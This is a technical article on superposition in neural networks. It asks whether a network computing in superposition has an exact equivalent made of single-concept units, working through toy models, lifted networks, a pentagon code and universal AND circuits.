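# Whether a network computing in superposition has an exact equivalent made of single-concept units

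## Polysemantic neurons and the idea of a larger, cleaner network

A neural network uses superposition when it represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break trained networks into understandable parts, proposed superposition to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They also imagined a much larger counterpart to such a network, in which each unit represents a single feature. Whether this larger network could reproduce the original exactly, or only approximately, depends on what happens when features that share neurons are active together.

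### Neurons, layers and features

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. Theoretical work on superposition mostly uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, a neuron that receives 3 and 1 outputs 4. If it receives 1 and 3, the total is −2 and the output is 0. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, a = ReLU(Wx + b), where each row of W holds one neuron's weights. The layer's outputs, called its activations, form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and this point is the input to the next layer.

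A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "the text is in French", but the term is surprisingly hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set most of the terms used here. They wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes the meaning of "feature" depend on the larger, cleaner network before anyone has shown that such a network exists.

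The same paper treats each feature i as a direction wᵢ, a fixed list of numbers with one per neuron. The feature also has a current value fᵢ, and the activations are the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … over all features. If a feature's direction points along a single neuron and no other feature contributes to that neuron, the neuron is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 contain many monosemantic neurons that detect curves, but monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models, as Elhage and colleagues observed.

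Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), takes two features, each on its own neuron, and rotates their directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back restores the original code. Such a code has a clean version that needs no extra units. This is no longer possible when features outnumber dimensions, because their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

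### Why sparse features can share dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network in superposition represents features along these almost perpendicular directions. This causes interference, because reading one feature's value along its direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

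The smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work out in full, has two features with values 0 or 1 and a single dimension to hold them. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The readings are correct when at most one feature is active. If neither is active, h is 0 and both readings are 0. If only the first is active, h is 1 and the readings are (1, 0). If only the second is active, h is −1 and the readings are (0, 1). If both are active, h is 0 again, so both features are wrongly read as absent.

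Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p. The code then fails with probability p², and its total squared error averages 2p². Keeping the first feature perfectly and always reporting the second as absent gives an average error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better for any p below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller (0.0002 against 0.01). The gain depends on the ReLU, because a purely linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

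Three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, behave much the same way. When only one is active, its overlaps with the other two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the reading is exact at any strength. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero. The layer's state is then the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

Training produces codes like these. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. As in the two-feature example, the benefit of storing an extra feature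 shrinks in proportion to p, while the damage from collisions shrinks as p², so the benefit outweighs the damage when features are rare enough. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features.

### From storing features to simulating a larger network

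All of that is storage, in which a layer compresses a value and a decoder recovers it. Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, and a layer does not compute "French legal text" just by keeping "French" and "legal text" readable. Computation in superposition means computing more new features than there are neurons. The claim that networks do this is stronger than the claim that they store features in superposition, and it needs its own evidence. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) criticized earlier toy models for involving almost no computation.

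One of Elhage and colleagues' models, described below, performs a computation, and it led them to suggest that the networks observed in practice are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". They called the larger network the hypothetical disentangled model and pictured it as "representing the exact same features but with no interference", with a neuron for each feature. In their storage experiments, they treated the synthetic input vector as the activations of this model and the trained network's small hidden layer as what a researcher would observe.

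Two later reviews repeat this idea. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes observed networks as compressed simulations of larger, sparser ones, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the polysemantic network as a highly compressed approximation of a much larger monosemantic one. These descriptions add no evidence for the hypothesis, though "approximation" is the right word.

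### The absolute-value network

The model that performs a computation learns to take the absolute value of a number. Two ReLU neurons can do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = 0.7, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0. For x = −0.7, the outputs swap. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three features and six hidden neurons on this task, and it learned this solution. At two neurons per feature, 100 features need 200 neurons that each serve a single feature.

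"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes networks trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with only 40 hidden neurons. Each input was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Training minimised squared error, with the error on feature i weighted by 0.8ⁱ. When inputs were active always or 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature, which allows 40 neurons to compute 20 absolute values cleanly. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic, and these carried the less important features. At 0.1%, every neuron was polysemantic. The paper concludes that training finds solutions that usefully approximate the computation even when each neuron encodes a mix of features.

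The experiment shows neurons being shared by features that all need a nonlinear function, but it doesn't show that 40 neurons can compute 100 absolute values to any particular accuracy. The loss weights feature i by 0.8ⁱ, so the first 20 features carry almost 99% of the total weight, and the hundredth has less than a billionth of the weight of the first. A network could therefore score very well on this loss while doing almost nothing for most of the other 80. The authors also warn against comparing losses across sparsity levels, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

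In a less crowded version of the model, Elhage and colleagues traced a pattern that they named asymmetric superposition. One neuron reads two features with unequal weights, for example 2 and −½, and writes to their outputs with weights of reciprocal size, ½ and 2. If x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's activation is 1, so it sends 0.5 to the first output, which is correct, and 2 to the second, which should be 0. In such cases, another neuron pushes the second output below 0, and the ReLU at the output sets it to 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −0.5, the activation is 0.25, so the second output receives the correct 0.5 and the first receives an unwanted 0.125. Most of the interference therefore runs from the first feature to the second, where another neuron can suppress it.

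When both inputs are active, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the activation is 1.25 and the shared neuron sends 0.625 to the first output instead of 0.5. The second output is still suppressed, even though it should now be 0.5. Any suppression beyond what is needed to cancel the stray 2 reduces that value. Such errors remain after training because training inputs with both features active are rare.

Later experiments have made the training evidence look less robust than it did in 2022. Shi and colleagues review several on a similar task, computing the elementwise ReLU of 100 sparse features with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported a lower loss than a network could reach by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, and took this as a sign that their network computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the architecture had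 added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) retrained the network without the mixture. Under squared error, it computed half of the features and dropped the other half, as a naive design would. The errors evened out across features only when they raised the error to a higher power, which penalizes large individual errors more. With the fourth power, they found a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. That network's outputs were too small, with an average slope of about 0.81, where an exact ReLU would have a slope of 1.

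The target function differs from the absolute value, so this does not overturn the 2022 result. But it suggests that training produces computation in superposition only under some losses. When it does, the approximation can be quite inaccurate.

### Why a counterpart would be useful, and what the hypothesis leaves open

The hypothetical disentangled model mainly appeals to interpretability researchers because a list of its units would be a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and such a claim covers the whole network. They expected the list to include a feature for deception, since a model that represents the world will also represent bad behaviour, so the claim they had in mind was that no deception feature takes part in some particular set of circuits. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025)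 give a related reason in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They came to see the weights that interference produces as a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole.

A conclusion about the clean network applies to the real one only where the two agree. If they agree only approximately, or only on most inputs, a claim about what the real network never does still needs an argument about the remaining inputs, however rare they are. In a disproportionate share of those inputs, several features that share neurons are active together. The network can get these inputs wrong because they are rare in training, so errors on them add little to the training loss.

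Under the hypothesis, the two networks agree only approximately. Elhage and colleagues wrote that a network in superposition likely performs as well as a significantly larger monosemantic one, but two networks can perform equally well while disagreeing on many inputs. They also wrote that a polysemantic neuron could always be split into dedicated neurons, one per feature, with no extra computation if only active neurons require any, except where interference would have hurt the model anyway. That exception is harmless if the goal is a good model, but it is the entire difficulty if the goal is to compute the same function. *From Approximation to Emergence* states explicitly that every feature need not be recovered exactly, as long as the errors are too small to damage the downstream objective.

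The hypothetical model therefore differs by definition from the observed network wherever interference changes an output. On the input (0.5, −0.5), the model returns 0.5 for the first feature, while the shared neuron in the example above contributes 0.625. An exact equivalent would have to match the network's actual output, errors included, on this and every other relevant input. The hypothesis leaves open whether a network with a bounded number of single-feature units could do that.

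## What an exact monosemantic equivalent would have to be

Whether such a network exists depends on the conditions it has to meet. There are four:

1. On every admissible input, meaning every input in some agreed set, its output equals the original network's actual output.
2. Each of its units stands for one concept.
3. It is sparse in two respects. Few units are active on any one input, and each unit has few connections.
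4. The number of units stays within a bound, such as a fixed polynomial in the number of features.

Under the superposition hypothesis, the hypothetical disentangled model already has the last three properties. Exact equality is the new requirement, and it is easily confused with two weaker relations between networks.

### Equal function, equal circuit and equal loss

When both features in the two-feature code h = f₁ − f₂ are active, the network outputs (0, 0). Its clean circuit, the interference-free computation it approximates, outputs (1, 1). A second network that outputs (1, 1) on this input is more accurate than the first but not equivalent to it.

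Networks with several layers also have clean circuits, which *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) calls feature circuits. In a feature circuit, each feature is a specific function of some of the features in the previous layer. In one simple example, the first layer computes ANDs of pairs of features and the second layer computes the OR of the results. This description doesn't include neurons, so it leaves out any errors that come from features sharing them.

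Equal loss is an even weaker condition. If two features are equally rare, a network that keeps only the first has the same average error as one that keeps only the second, but their outputs differ whenever at least one of the features is active.

Two trained networks can also share a clean circuit without computing the same function. In a note they describe as very preliminary, Olah and colleagues trained the same small model twice from different random seeds. After full training, the clean circuit's weights agreed perfectly between the two networks, but the weights that came from interference did not. Each network would therefore need its own exact equivalent, even though the same clean circuit describes both.

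Formal definitions in this field mostly measure distance from the clean circuit. Hänni and colleagues call a feature ε-linearly represented if some read-off vector, a fixed list of weights on the neurons, recovers its value to within ε on every input considered. They contrast this with an older standard that only requires the error to be small on average. Their version ensures that a later layer can compute with the features. A hyperplane that separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't would not ensure this, because the gap between them can be arbitrarily small, and even another layer may be unable to compute the AND of two such features. Both error standards compare the reading with the feature's true value, so a network can meet either one while making small errors, and neither tests whether a second network makes the same errors.

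The same is true of a proposal by Elhage and colleagues to "unfold" a network's activations. If researchers knew all the feature directions, they could with high probability find the true feature values using compressed sensing, a family of methods for recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. A larger network that computed with those values would no longer make the original's mistakes.

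### Two exact equivalents that are too easy

Exact equality is easy to achieve if we drop the other conditions. In the storage model that Elhage and colleagues trained, the input is a list of feature values x. A matrix W, with one column per feature and one row per dimension, compresses the list, and the network reads the features back as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Suppose the model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature is either 0 or 1, and at most three are active at once. The table compares the compressed layer with three possible replacements, using counts calculated for this report rather than taken from a paper.

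| Network | Equal to the actual output? | One concept per unit? | Active units per input | Inputs per unit | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original compressed layer | Yes | No | Up to 20 | Usually 100 | 20 |
| Clean circuit | Not where interference changes the output | Yes | At most 3 | 1 | 100 |
| Lookup table | Yes | Debatable | 1 | 100 | 166,751 |
| Lifted network | Yes | Debatable | Depends on interference | Usually 100 | 100 |

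The lookup table has 166,751 units, one for each admissible input pattern. One pattern has no active features, 100 have one, 4,950 have two and 161,700 have three. The unit for a pattern with k active features adds up those k features, subtracts all the others and adds a bias of 1 − k. If the input matches the pattern, the total is 1. Any mismatch lowers the total by at least 1, so the ReLU returns 0 on all other patterns. The unit's output weights copy the original network's output on that pattern, including its errors.

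This table has as few active units as possible, but its connections aren't sparse at all, because every unit takes input from all 100 features. A polynomial bound on the number of units is also too loose by itself. With at most three active features, the table grows roughly as the cube of the number of features, which is a polynomial. With at most ten, 100 features need about 19 trillion units, and with no limit they need 2¹⁰⁰. A useful bound therefore needs an exponent that doesn't rise with the number of active features.

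Even a lookup table that grows only with the cube of the number of features is too large to build at realistic sizes. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) puts the number of features in large models at hundreds of millions or more, and describes even one neuron per feature as infeasible without a much larger model. For 100 million features with at most three active, the table would need about 1.7 × 10²³ units. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many inputs, so no finite table can cover them all.

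The lifted network multiplies the two matrices in advance, giving U = WᵀW. Its output is ReLU(Ux + b), with one unit per feature and no compressed layer. This is the same function the original network computes, so the outputs match exactly on every input, including fractional feature values. The entry of U in row i and column j is the effective weight from feature j to the unit for feature i.

This doesn't settle the question for the storage model, because connections matter too. In a typical code, almost every entry of U is nonzero. The unit for "the text is in French" then has a weight from each of the 99 other features, and anyone who wants to know what makes it fire has to consider all of them. These weights can't all be tiny. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* quotes a standard bound which implies that when 100 directions of length 1 share 20 dimensions, at least one pair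 must overlap by 0.2 or more.

In one model from Olah and colleagues, a clean circuit connects 128 features to one another through a sparse random matrix, and the network compresses this circuit into 16 dimensions. Based on the densities they report, the clean circuit has about 205 connections, while U has 16,384 entries. The number of entries in U grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues already work with tens of millions of features and worry that they will need billions, so they consider it intractable to compute every effective weight in a large model.

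U doesn't have to be dense, though. In the two-feature code, the lifted network's two units compute ReLU(f₁ − f₂) and ReLU(f₂ − f₁), so each unit has two connections. A code made of many such opposed pairs is just as sparse, because directions from different pairs are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues found that their storage networks often sorted features into small groups with no interference between groups. For such codes, the lifted network is exact, narrow and sparsely connected. The only doubt is whether a unit that computes ReLU(f₁ − f₂) stands for the first feature.

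The bigger limitation is that the trick needs a purely linear compressed layer. When the shared neurons have their own ReLUs, as in the absolute-value network, the two matrices can't be multiplied together. The neuron that reads two features with weights 2 and −½, for example, has an activation of 0.75 when both features are 0.5. If one dedicated neuron per feature replaced it, with the same weights, the activations would be 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The lifted network is therefore an exact equivalent for storage in superposition, but it doesn't show how to build one for computation in superposition.

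### Five features in a plane

A pentagon is small enough to check in full. Put five features in a plane at intervals of 72 degrees. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.309, and directions two steps apart have a cosine of −0.809. Let U hold these cosines, with 1 for each feature's overlap with itself. Scaling the weights and adding a bias so that a single active feature reads as exactly 1 and its neighbours as exactly 0 gives

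output = ReLU(1.447Ux − 0.447).

These weights and the outputs below are calculated from the geometry. Elhage and colleagues trained on feature values spread between 0 and 1, so their networks would not learn exactly these numbers. Their trained pentagons do have a slightly negative bias and longer directions to compensate for it.

The clean circuit here is the identity, which copies each feature to its own output. When only feature 1 is active, its own unit receives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The units for its neighbours, features 2 and 5, receive 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. The remaining two receive −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network matches the identity exactly on this input and, by symmetry, on every input with one active feature. It also matches when no feature is active, since every unit then receives −0.447, which the ReLU turns into 0.

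When features 1 and 2 are both active, each of their units receives 1.447 × 1.309 − 0.447 = 1.447, so the network outputs the right features with values that are too large. The error is worse when features 1 and 3 are both active. Each of their units then receives 1.447 × 0.191 − 0.447, which is negative, so both features read as absent. Feature 2 lies between them and overlaps positively with both, so its unit receives 1.447 × 0.618 − 0.447 = 0.447, and it reads as present although it is inactive.

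The network matches the identity on only six of the 32 possible on-off patterns, namely the empty pattern and the five single features. It outputs the right set of features with the wrong values on ten others. The lifted network matches the original on all 32, including the input for which the original outputs feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3.

If at most one feature is active at a time, the identity meets all four conditions. It is exact and needs only five units with one connection each. If two features can be active at once, it fails the first condition. So whether two networks are exactly equivalent depends on which inputs are allowed.

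The admissible set also has to specify which values a feature can take. If feature 1 is active at half strength, its unit outputs 0.276 instead of 0.5, and below a strength of 0.309 the unit outputs 0, so the identity is wrong even for single features.

### Which inputs should count

No choice of bias reads every pair of active features correctly. When features 1 and 3 are active, their overlaps with feature 2 add up to 0.618, and feature 2 should read as absent. When features 2 and 4 are active, the total for feature 2 is 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, and it should read as present. Any threshold low enough to detect feature 2 in the second case would also report it in the first. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a general version of this test, which gives the largest number of active features for which some choice of biases always reports the right set, and that number is one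 for the pentagon.

This is a failure of the readout rather than the code. All 16 on-off patterns with at most two active features land on different points of the plane, so a decoder with more units could distinguish them. This no longer holds if features can have fractional strengths, because features 1 and 3 together land on the same point as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. The original network must give the same output for both inputs, but the identity function gives different outputs, so no change to the decoder could make the network match the identity.

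In larger codes, the number of active features a network can handle depends heavily on whether agreement has to hold on every sparse input or only on almost every one. The same paper gives an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where the overlap between every pair of directions has size 1/7. By its criterion, a suitable bias handles every input with up to three active features, but no bias handles every input with four. Yet the network correctly reports all six active features in the input the paper uses to illustrate the code. In codes like this, the number of active features a network can handle on every input grows only as the square root of the number of dimensions, d. If the network only has to succeed on almost all random inputs, that number can grow nearly in proportion to d, as d divided by the logarithm of the number of features. These results concern only which features the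 network reports as active, not their exact values.

A limit on the number of active features can also exclude many ordinary inputs. In one of the models that Olah and colleagues trained, each of 100 features is active 2% of the time. On average two are active, but more than three are active on about 14% of inputs, assuming the features are independent. A replacement that is exact for up to three active features is not guaranteed to be exact on those inputs.

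In a deeper network, the sparsity condition must also cover the intermediate layers. Ten active features produce 45 active pairs, so a layer that computes every pairwise AND can output many more active features than it receives. Hänni and colleagues therefore call a circuit s-sparse on an input only if at most s features are active at every layer, so the admissible set depends on the circuit as well as the input data.

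### What can count as one concept

The condition that each unit stands for one concept is the hardest to define. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a neuron monosemantic if it activates exactly when a certain feature is present. By that test, the lifted pentagon isn't monosemantic once pairs are admissible. When an input contains features 1 and 3 but not 2, the unit for feature 2 fires and the unit for feature 1 doesn't.

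Every exact equivalent has this problem at its outputs, because those outputs must reproduce the original's errors. The condition can therefore apply only to the units before the output. For example, each of these units might represent a single feature or an AND of features, and each output would be a weighted sum of them.

What those units may represent depends on how "feature" is defined. Elhage and colleagues considered a definition that counts any function of the input as a feature. Under it, every unit in every network is monosemantic, so the condition excludes nothing. They objected that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that a mixture of the two does not, and that the same features form reliably across different models. They also considered counting only properties that humans can understand, but objected that a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold,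 might discover an important chemical structure that nobody understands at first.

"Toy Models of Superposition" prefers to define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably give its own neuron. A footnote compares this to the epsilon-delta definitions of calculus, because for each feature there has to be some size of network at which it gets its own neuron. But the paper also suggests that arbitrarily large networks can still have a large fraction of their features in superposition. Even if every feature gets its own neuron in some large enough network, there may be no single network in which all the features do. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee an exact equivalent, which has to be a single network of bounded size.

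The networks that Hänni and colleagues construct contain a hard case for all of these definitions. They compute many ANDs with few neurons by having each neuron add up a random subset of the features and subtract 1, so that it is active when at least two of them are. Suppose one neuron's subset has ten unrelated features, including French text, dates and mentions of birds. The neuron seems polysemantic because any of 45 different pairs can activate it, but the short rule "at least two of these ten features are present" completely describes when it fires.

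If any function of the input is a feature, this rule counts as one. People can understand the rule, so it arguably also passes the test of human understanding, even though it lists ten unrelated things. The definition based on large networks probably excludes the rule. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features out of 100, so two networks with random subsets would almost never share one.

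An "at least two of ten" rule can define an ordinary feature. For example, doctors diagnose some conditions when a patient has any two symptoms from a list, and a unit could represent such a diagnosis. The random subset looks different only because nothing else connects its members, and the neuron's weights don't show whether a subset's members have such a connection.

More familiar units depend on the same kind of judgement. Hänni and colleagues describe a neuron that computes the AND of one pair of features as monosemantic because "it represents a single natural feature". That is reasonable for "French" and "legal text". But 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and many will be as unrelated as "French" and "mentions a bird". The ANDs of those pairs count as features because the circuit is supposed to output them.

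Theoretical work avoids this problem by starting from a list of features, usually the ones in the clean circuit, and calling a unit monosemantic if it corresponds to one item on the list. This makes the condition precise, but the list must not be too long. If it includes every pattern of up to three active features, all 166,751 units of the lookup table are monosemantic. The limit on width and the list of concepts therefore have to be chosen together. With 100 features, allowing a unit for the AND of any two can add 4,950 units, and allowing ANDs of three can add another 161,700.

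## Boolean circuits that compute more features than they have neurons

The universal AND circuit, or U-AND, is a standard test case for computation in superposition. It takes m features that are each 0 or 1 and returns the AND of every pair, so for 100 features it returns the 4,950 pairwise ANDs. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) introduced it in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a set of lightly edited research notes, and Hänni and colleagues later expanded part of the notes into a paper with proofs. The researchers started from a known clean circuit and built a compressed network to imitate it, so readers can compare the two directly.

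ANDs are a natural choice because other boolean functions are weighted sums of them. For example, "exactly one of x and y is active" (XOR) equals x + y − 2(x AND y). One neuron computes an AND exactly, since ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. The clean circuit uses one such neuron per pair.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

The compressed network consists of the "at least two" neurons from the previous section. Each neuron sums a random subset of the features and subtracts 1. We read off the AND of two features by averaging the activations of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

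Suppose four neurons read both "French" and "legal text", and one of the four also reads "contains a date". On a French legal text without a date, all four output 1, so the average is 1. If the text also has a date, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the average is 1.25. On a French text with a date that isn't a legal text, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.25, when the AND of "French" and "legal text" should be 0. These errors shrink if each pair shares many neurons and few of those neurons read any given third feature.

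The proof by Hänni and colleagues shows that a random choice of subsets achieves both. With d neurons, each feature connects to each neuron with probability p = log²m/√d, where log²m means (log m)². Multiplying d by p once for each feature gives the expected number of neurons that read a given group of features:

| Neurons that read | Expected number |
|---|---|
| One given feature | √d · log²m |
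| Two given features | log⁴m |
| Three given features | log⁶m/√d |
| Four given features | log⁸m/d |

The second row determines p. If p were much smaller than 1/√d, many pairs would share no neurons, and their ANDs would be unreadable. The logarithms make p large enough that every pair almost certainly shares enough neurons. As d grows, the number of neurons that read both features in a pair stays the same, while the number that also read a given third feature falls towards zero.

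Now suppose that at most s features are active. There are three cases for a given pair:

- If both features are active, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1. It outputs more only if it also reads another active feature.
- If one is active, a neuron in the average outputs 0 unless it also reads another active feature. In this case and the previous one, at most about s · log⁶m/√d neurons are wrong, each by at most about s. Dividing by the log⁴m neurons in the average bounds the error by about s² · log²m/√d.
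- If neither is active, a neuron has to read two other active features before it outputs anything. Few neurons do, so the bound drops to about s³ · log⁴m/d.

The errors in all three cases are positive or zero, because other active features can only raise a neuron's output. For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues bound them all by a constant times log⁴m/√d, so a width of about log⁸m/ε² keeps every error below ε. This width grows only as a power of log m, while the clean circuit's width grows as m². It is more sensitive to the error allowed, since halving ε takes four times as many neurons.

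### How large a network has to be before sharing helps

Logarithms raised to the eighth power are large even at ordinary sizes. For 100 features, log⁸m is about 200,000 (with natural logarithms), far more than 4,950. The formula is looser than necessary, so it's fairer to choose p directly. The table below uses p = 0.045 and a standard tail bound on random sums. It gives widths at which a random draw has at least a 99% chance of keeping every error below 0.1, if at most two features are active at once. Smaller widths may also work.

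| Features | Clean circuit | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 335,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 466,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 600,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 860,000 |

By this estimate, the random construction saves no neurons for 100 features, starts to save them at around 1,000 and saves a great many for a million. Vaintrob and colleagues studied only how the width grows, and they expected any real network using a similar method to differ from theirs in important ways to keep its errors low at finite size. So the theorem shows that computation in superposition is possible, but not that a model of a particular size does it this way.

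### Why every reading has to be accurate

The error limit of 0.1 matters because a linear formula can compute AND to within 0.25 without any neurons. The formula (x + y)/2 − 0.25 gives −0.25 when neither feature is active, 0.25 when one is and 0.75 when both are, so it is always 0.25 away from the correct value. The four neurons in the French example are no more accurate than this formula.

Vaintrob and colleagues raise an objection to their own work by asking what the layer has computed if the ANDs are already roughly readable from the inputs. They answer with the example (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₃ AND x₄). Adding the linear approximations of the two ANDs gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2. This equals ½ when only x₁ and x₂ are active, where the true sum is 1, and also when only x₁ and x₃ are active, where the true sum is 0. The linear formula therefore doesn't capture which features are paired. Reducing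 the error on each AND below ¼ requires a nonlinear layer, and a later layer that combines many ANDs needs each of them to be much more accurate than that.

This is why the theorem requires ε-linear representation, which keeps every reading within ε of the true value. Such readings are easy to use in further computation. For example, one ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two features to within 2ε by adding their readings and subtracting 1, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers.

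Linear separability, which only requires a hyperplane to divide the two groups of inputs, is not enough. Hänni and colleagues give the example of inputs (x₁, x₂) whose coordinates each run from −1 to 1. The first feature is present when x₁ > 0 and the second when x₂ > 0. The points (0.001, 0.5) and (−0.001, 0.5) are almost identical, but the AND of the two features is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second. The outputs of a layer with fixed weights can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so no layer can produce a reading close to 1 whenever both features are present and close to 0 otherwise.

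The paper wrongly makes the stronger claim that no single layer can make the AND in this example linearly separable. Three neurons are enough to compute the smaller of the two coordinates, as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is positive exactly when both features are present. But there is still no gap between the readings when both features are present and the readings when they aren't, so later layers can't recover clean zeros and ones, and the argument for ε-linear representation still holds.

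The choice of standard also affects which network training would produce. Suppose that one of the 4,950 ANDs is active and a network's readings are all off by 0.1. Its total squared error is 4,950 × 0.01 = 49.5, while a network that always outputs 0 has a total squared error of only 1. Vaintrob and colleagues use a comparison like this to argue that squared error penalizes interference too heavily to be a good guide to superposition. Using the fourth power of the error reverses the order, because the first network scores 4,950 × 0.0001 = 0.495 and the second still scores 1. This fits the experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a shared code appeared under the fourth power but not under squared error.

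### Inputs in superposition and larger circuits

So far, each feature has had its own input. In the middle of a network, the input features would usually also be in superposition, so a neuron can't read one without some interference. The neuron's weights are then the sum of the directions of all the features in its subset.

With d input dimensions and random directions, each active feature adds an error of about 1/√d, positive or negative, to the reading of every other feature. A neuron that reads N features sums N of these errors, which partly cancel and leave about √(N/d), so it starts to fire wrongly when N is close to d. Each neuron reads about pm features, and p is about 1/√d if we ignore logarithms, so the construction fails when m is around d^1.5, which means it needs about m^(2/3) neurons.

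That figure is from the paper's abstract, but the theorems give several others. The table omits logarithmic factors and, except in the last row, treats s as fixed.

| Result in Hänni and colleagues | What the network computes | Inputs | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Every pairwise AND | One per feature | 1/ε² |
| Abstract | Every pairwise AND | In superposition | m^(2/3) |
| Theorem 2 | Every pairwise AND | In superposition | √m/ε² |
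| Theorem 6 | Any sparse circuit of small fixed depth, in one layer | In superposition | √m |
| Theorem 8 | Deep sparse circuits, in many layers | In superposition | m^(2/3) · s² |

For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000. The two figures for pairwise ANDs are consistent because both are upper limits on the width needed. But the proof sketch for Theorem 2 uses the weights just described and omits the error calculation that is supposed to give √m. With only √m neurons, each would have to read about m^(3/4) features, far more than it can read before it starts to misfire. The √m figure therefore needs a different argument, and the paper's result on random weights, described below, supplies one for inputs with a fixed number of active features.

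A network may not need the AND of every pair of features, and Vaintrob and colleagues describe a version that computes only a chosen list of pairs. Each pair on the list gets its own small random set of neurons, and each feature connects to the sets of all the pairs it belongs to. This version can handle far more input features than the universal one, as long as the list has no more pairs than the layer has weights, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proves a lower bound consistent with this limit, about √(m′ log m′) neurons for m′ computed features. The bound doesn't rule out the tiny width in Theorem 1, because the weights of a U-AND network don't have to encode a chosen list of pairs.

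Larger ANDs need only small changes. For ANDs of n features, the bias becomes −(n − 1), so that a neuron fires only when at least n features in its subset are active. The connection probability rises to log²m/d^(1/n), so that every group of n features still shares some neurons. With ANDs of several sizes available, one layer can represent any function of a few features through its AND-expansion, which writes the function as a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, "at least two of x, y and z are active" is

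(x AND y) + (x AND z) + (y AND z) − 2(x AND y AND z).

When two features are active, one term equals 1 and the rest are 0. When all three are active, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1.

The errors add up too, so if each AND is accurate to within ε, this sum is only accurate to within 5ε. An output of a depth-L circuit with two-input gates can depend on 2^L features, so at depth 3 it can depend on eight features and its expansion into ANDs can have 256 terms. This is why Theorem 6 covers only shallow circuits. A network can instead use one layer of neurons for each layer of the circuit, but then the error can double at every layer. For deep circuits, Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers in between, and their guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit is sparse.

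### How well the clean circuit matches

U-AND is a favourable case for the hypothetical disentangled model because the clean circuit exists, with one unit per AND, and a theorem bounds how much it differs from the compressed network. But the two are not exactly equivalent, since for the French legal text with a date, the clean unit outputs 1 and the compressed network outputs 1.25.

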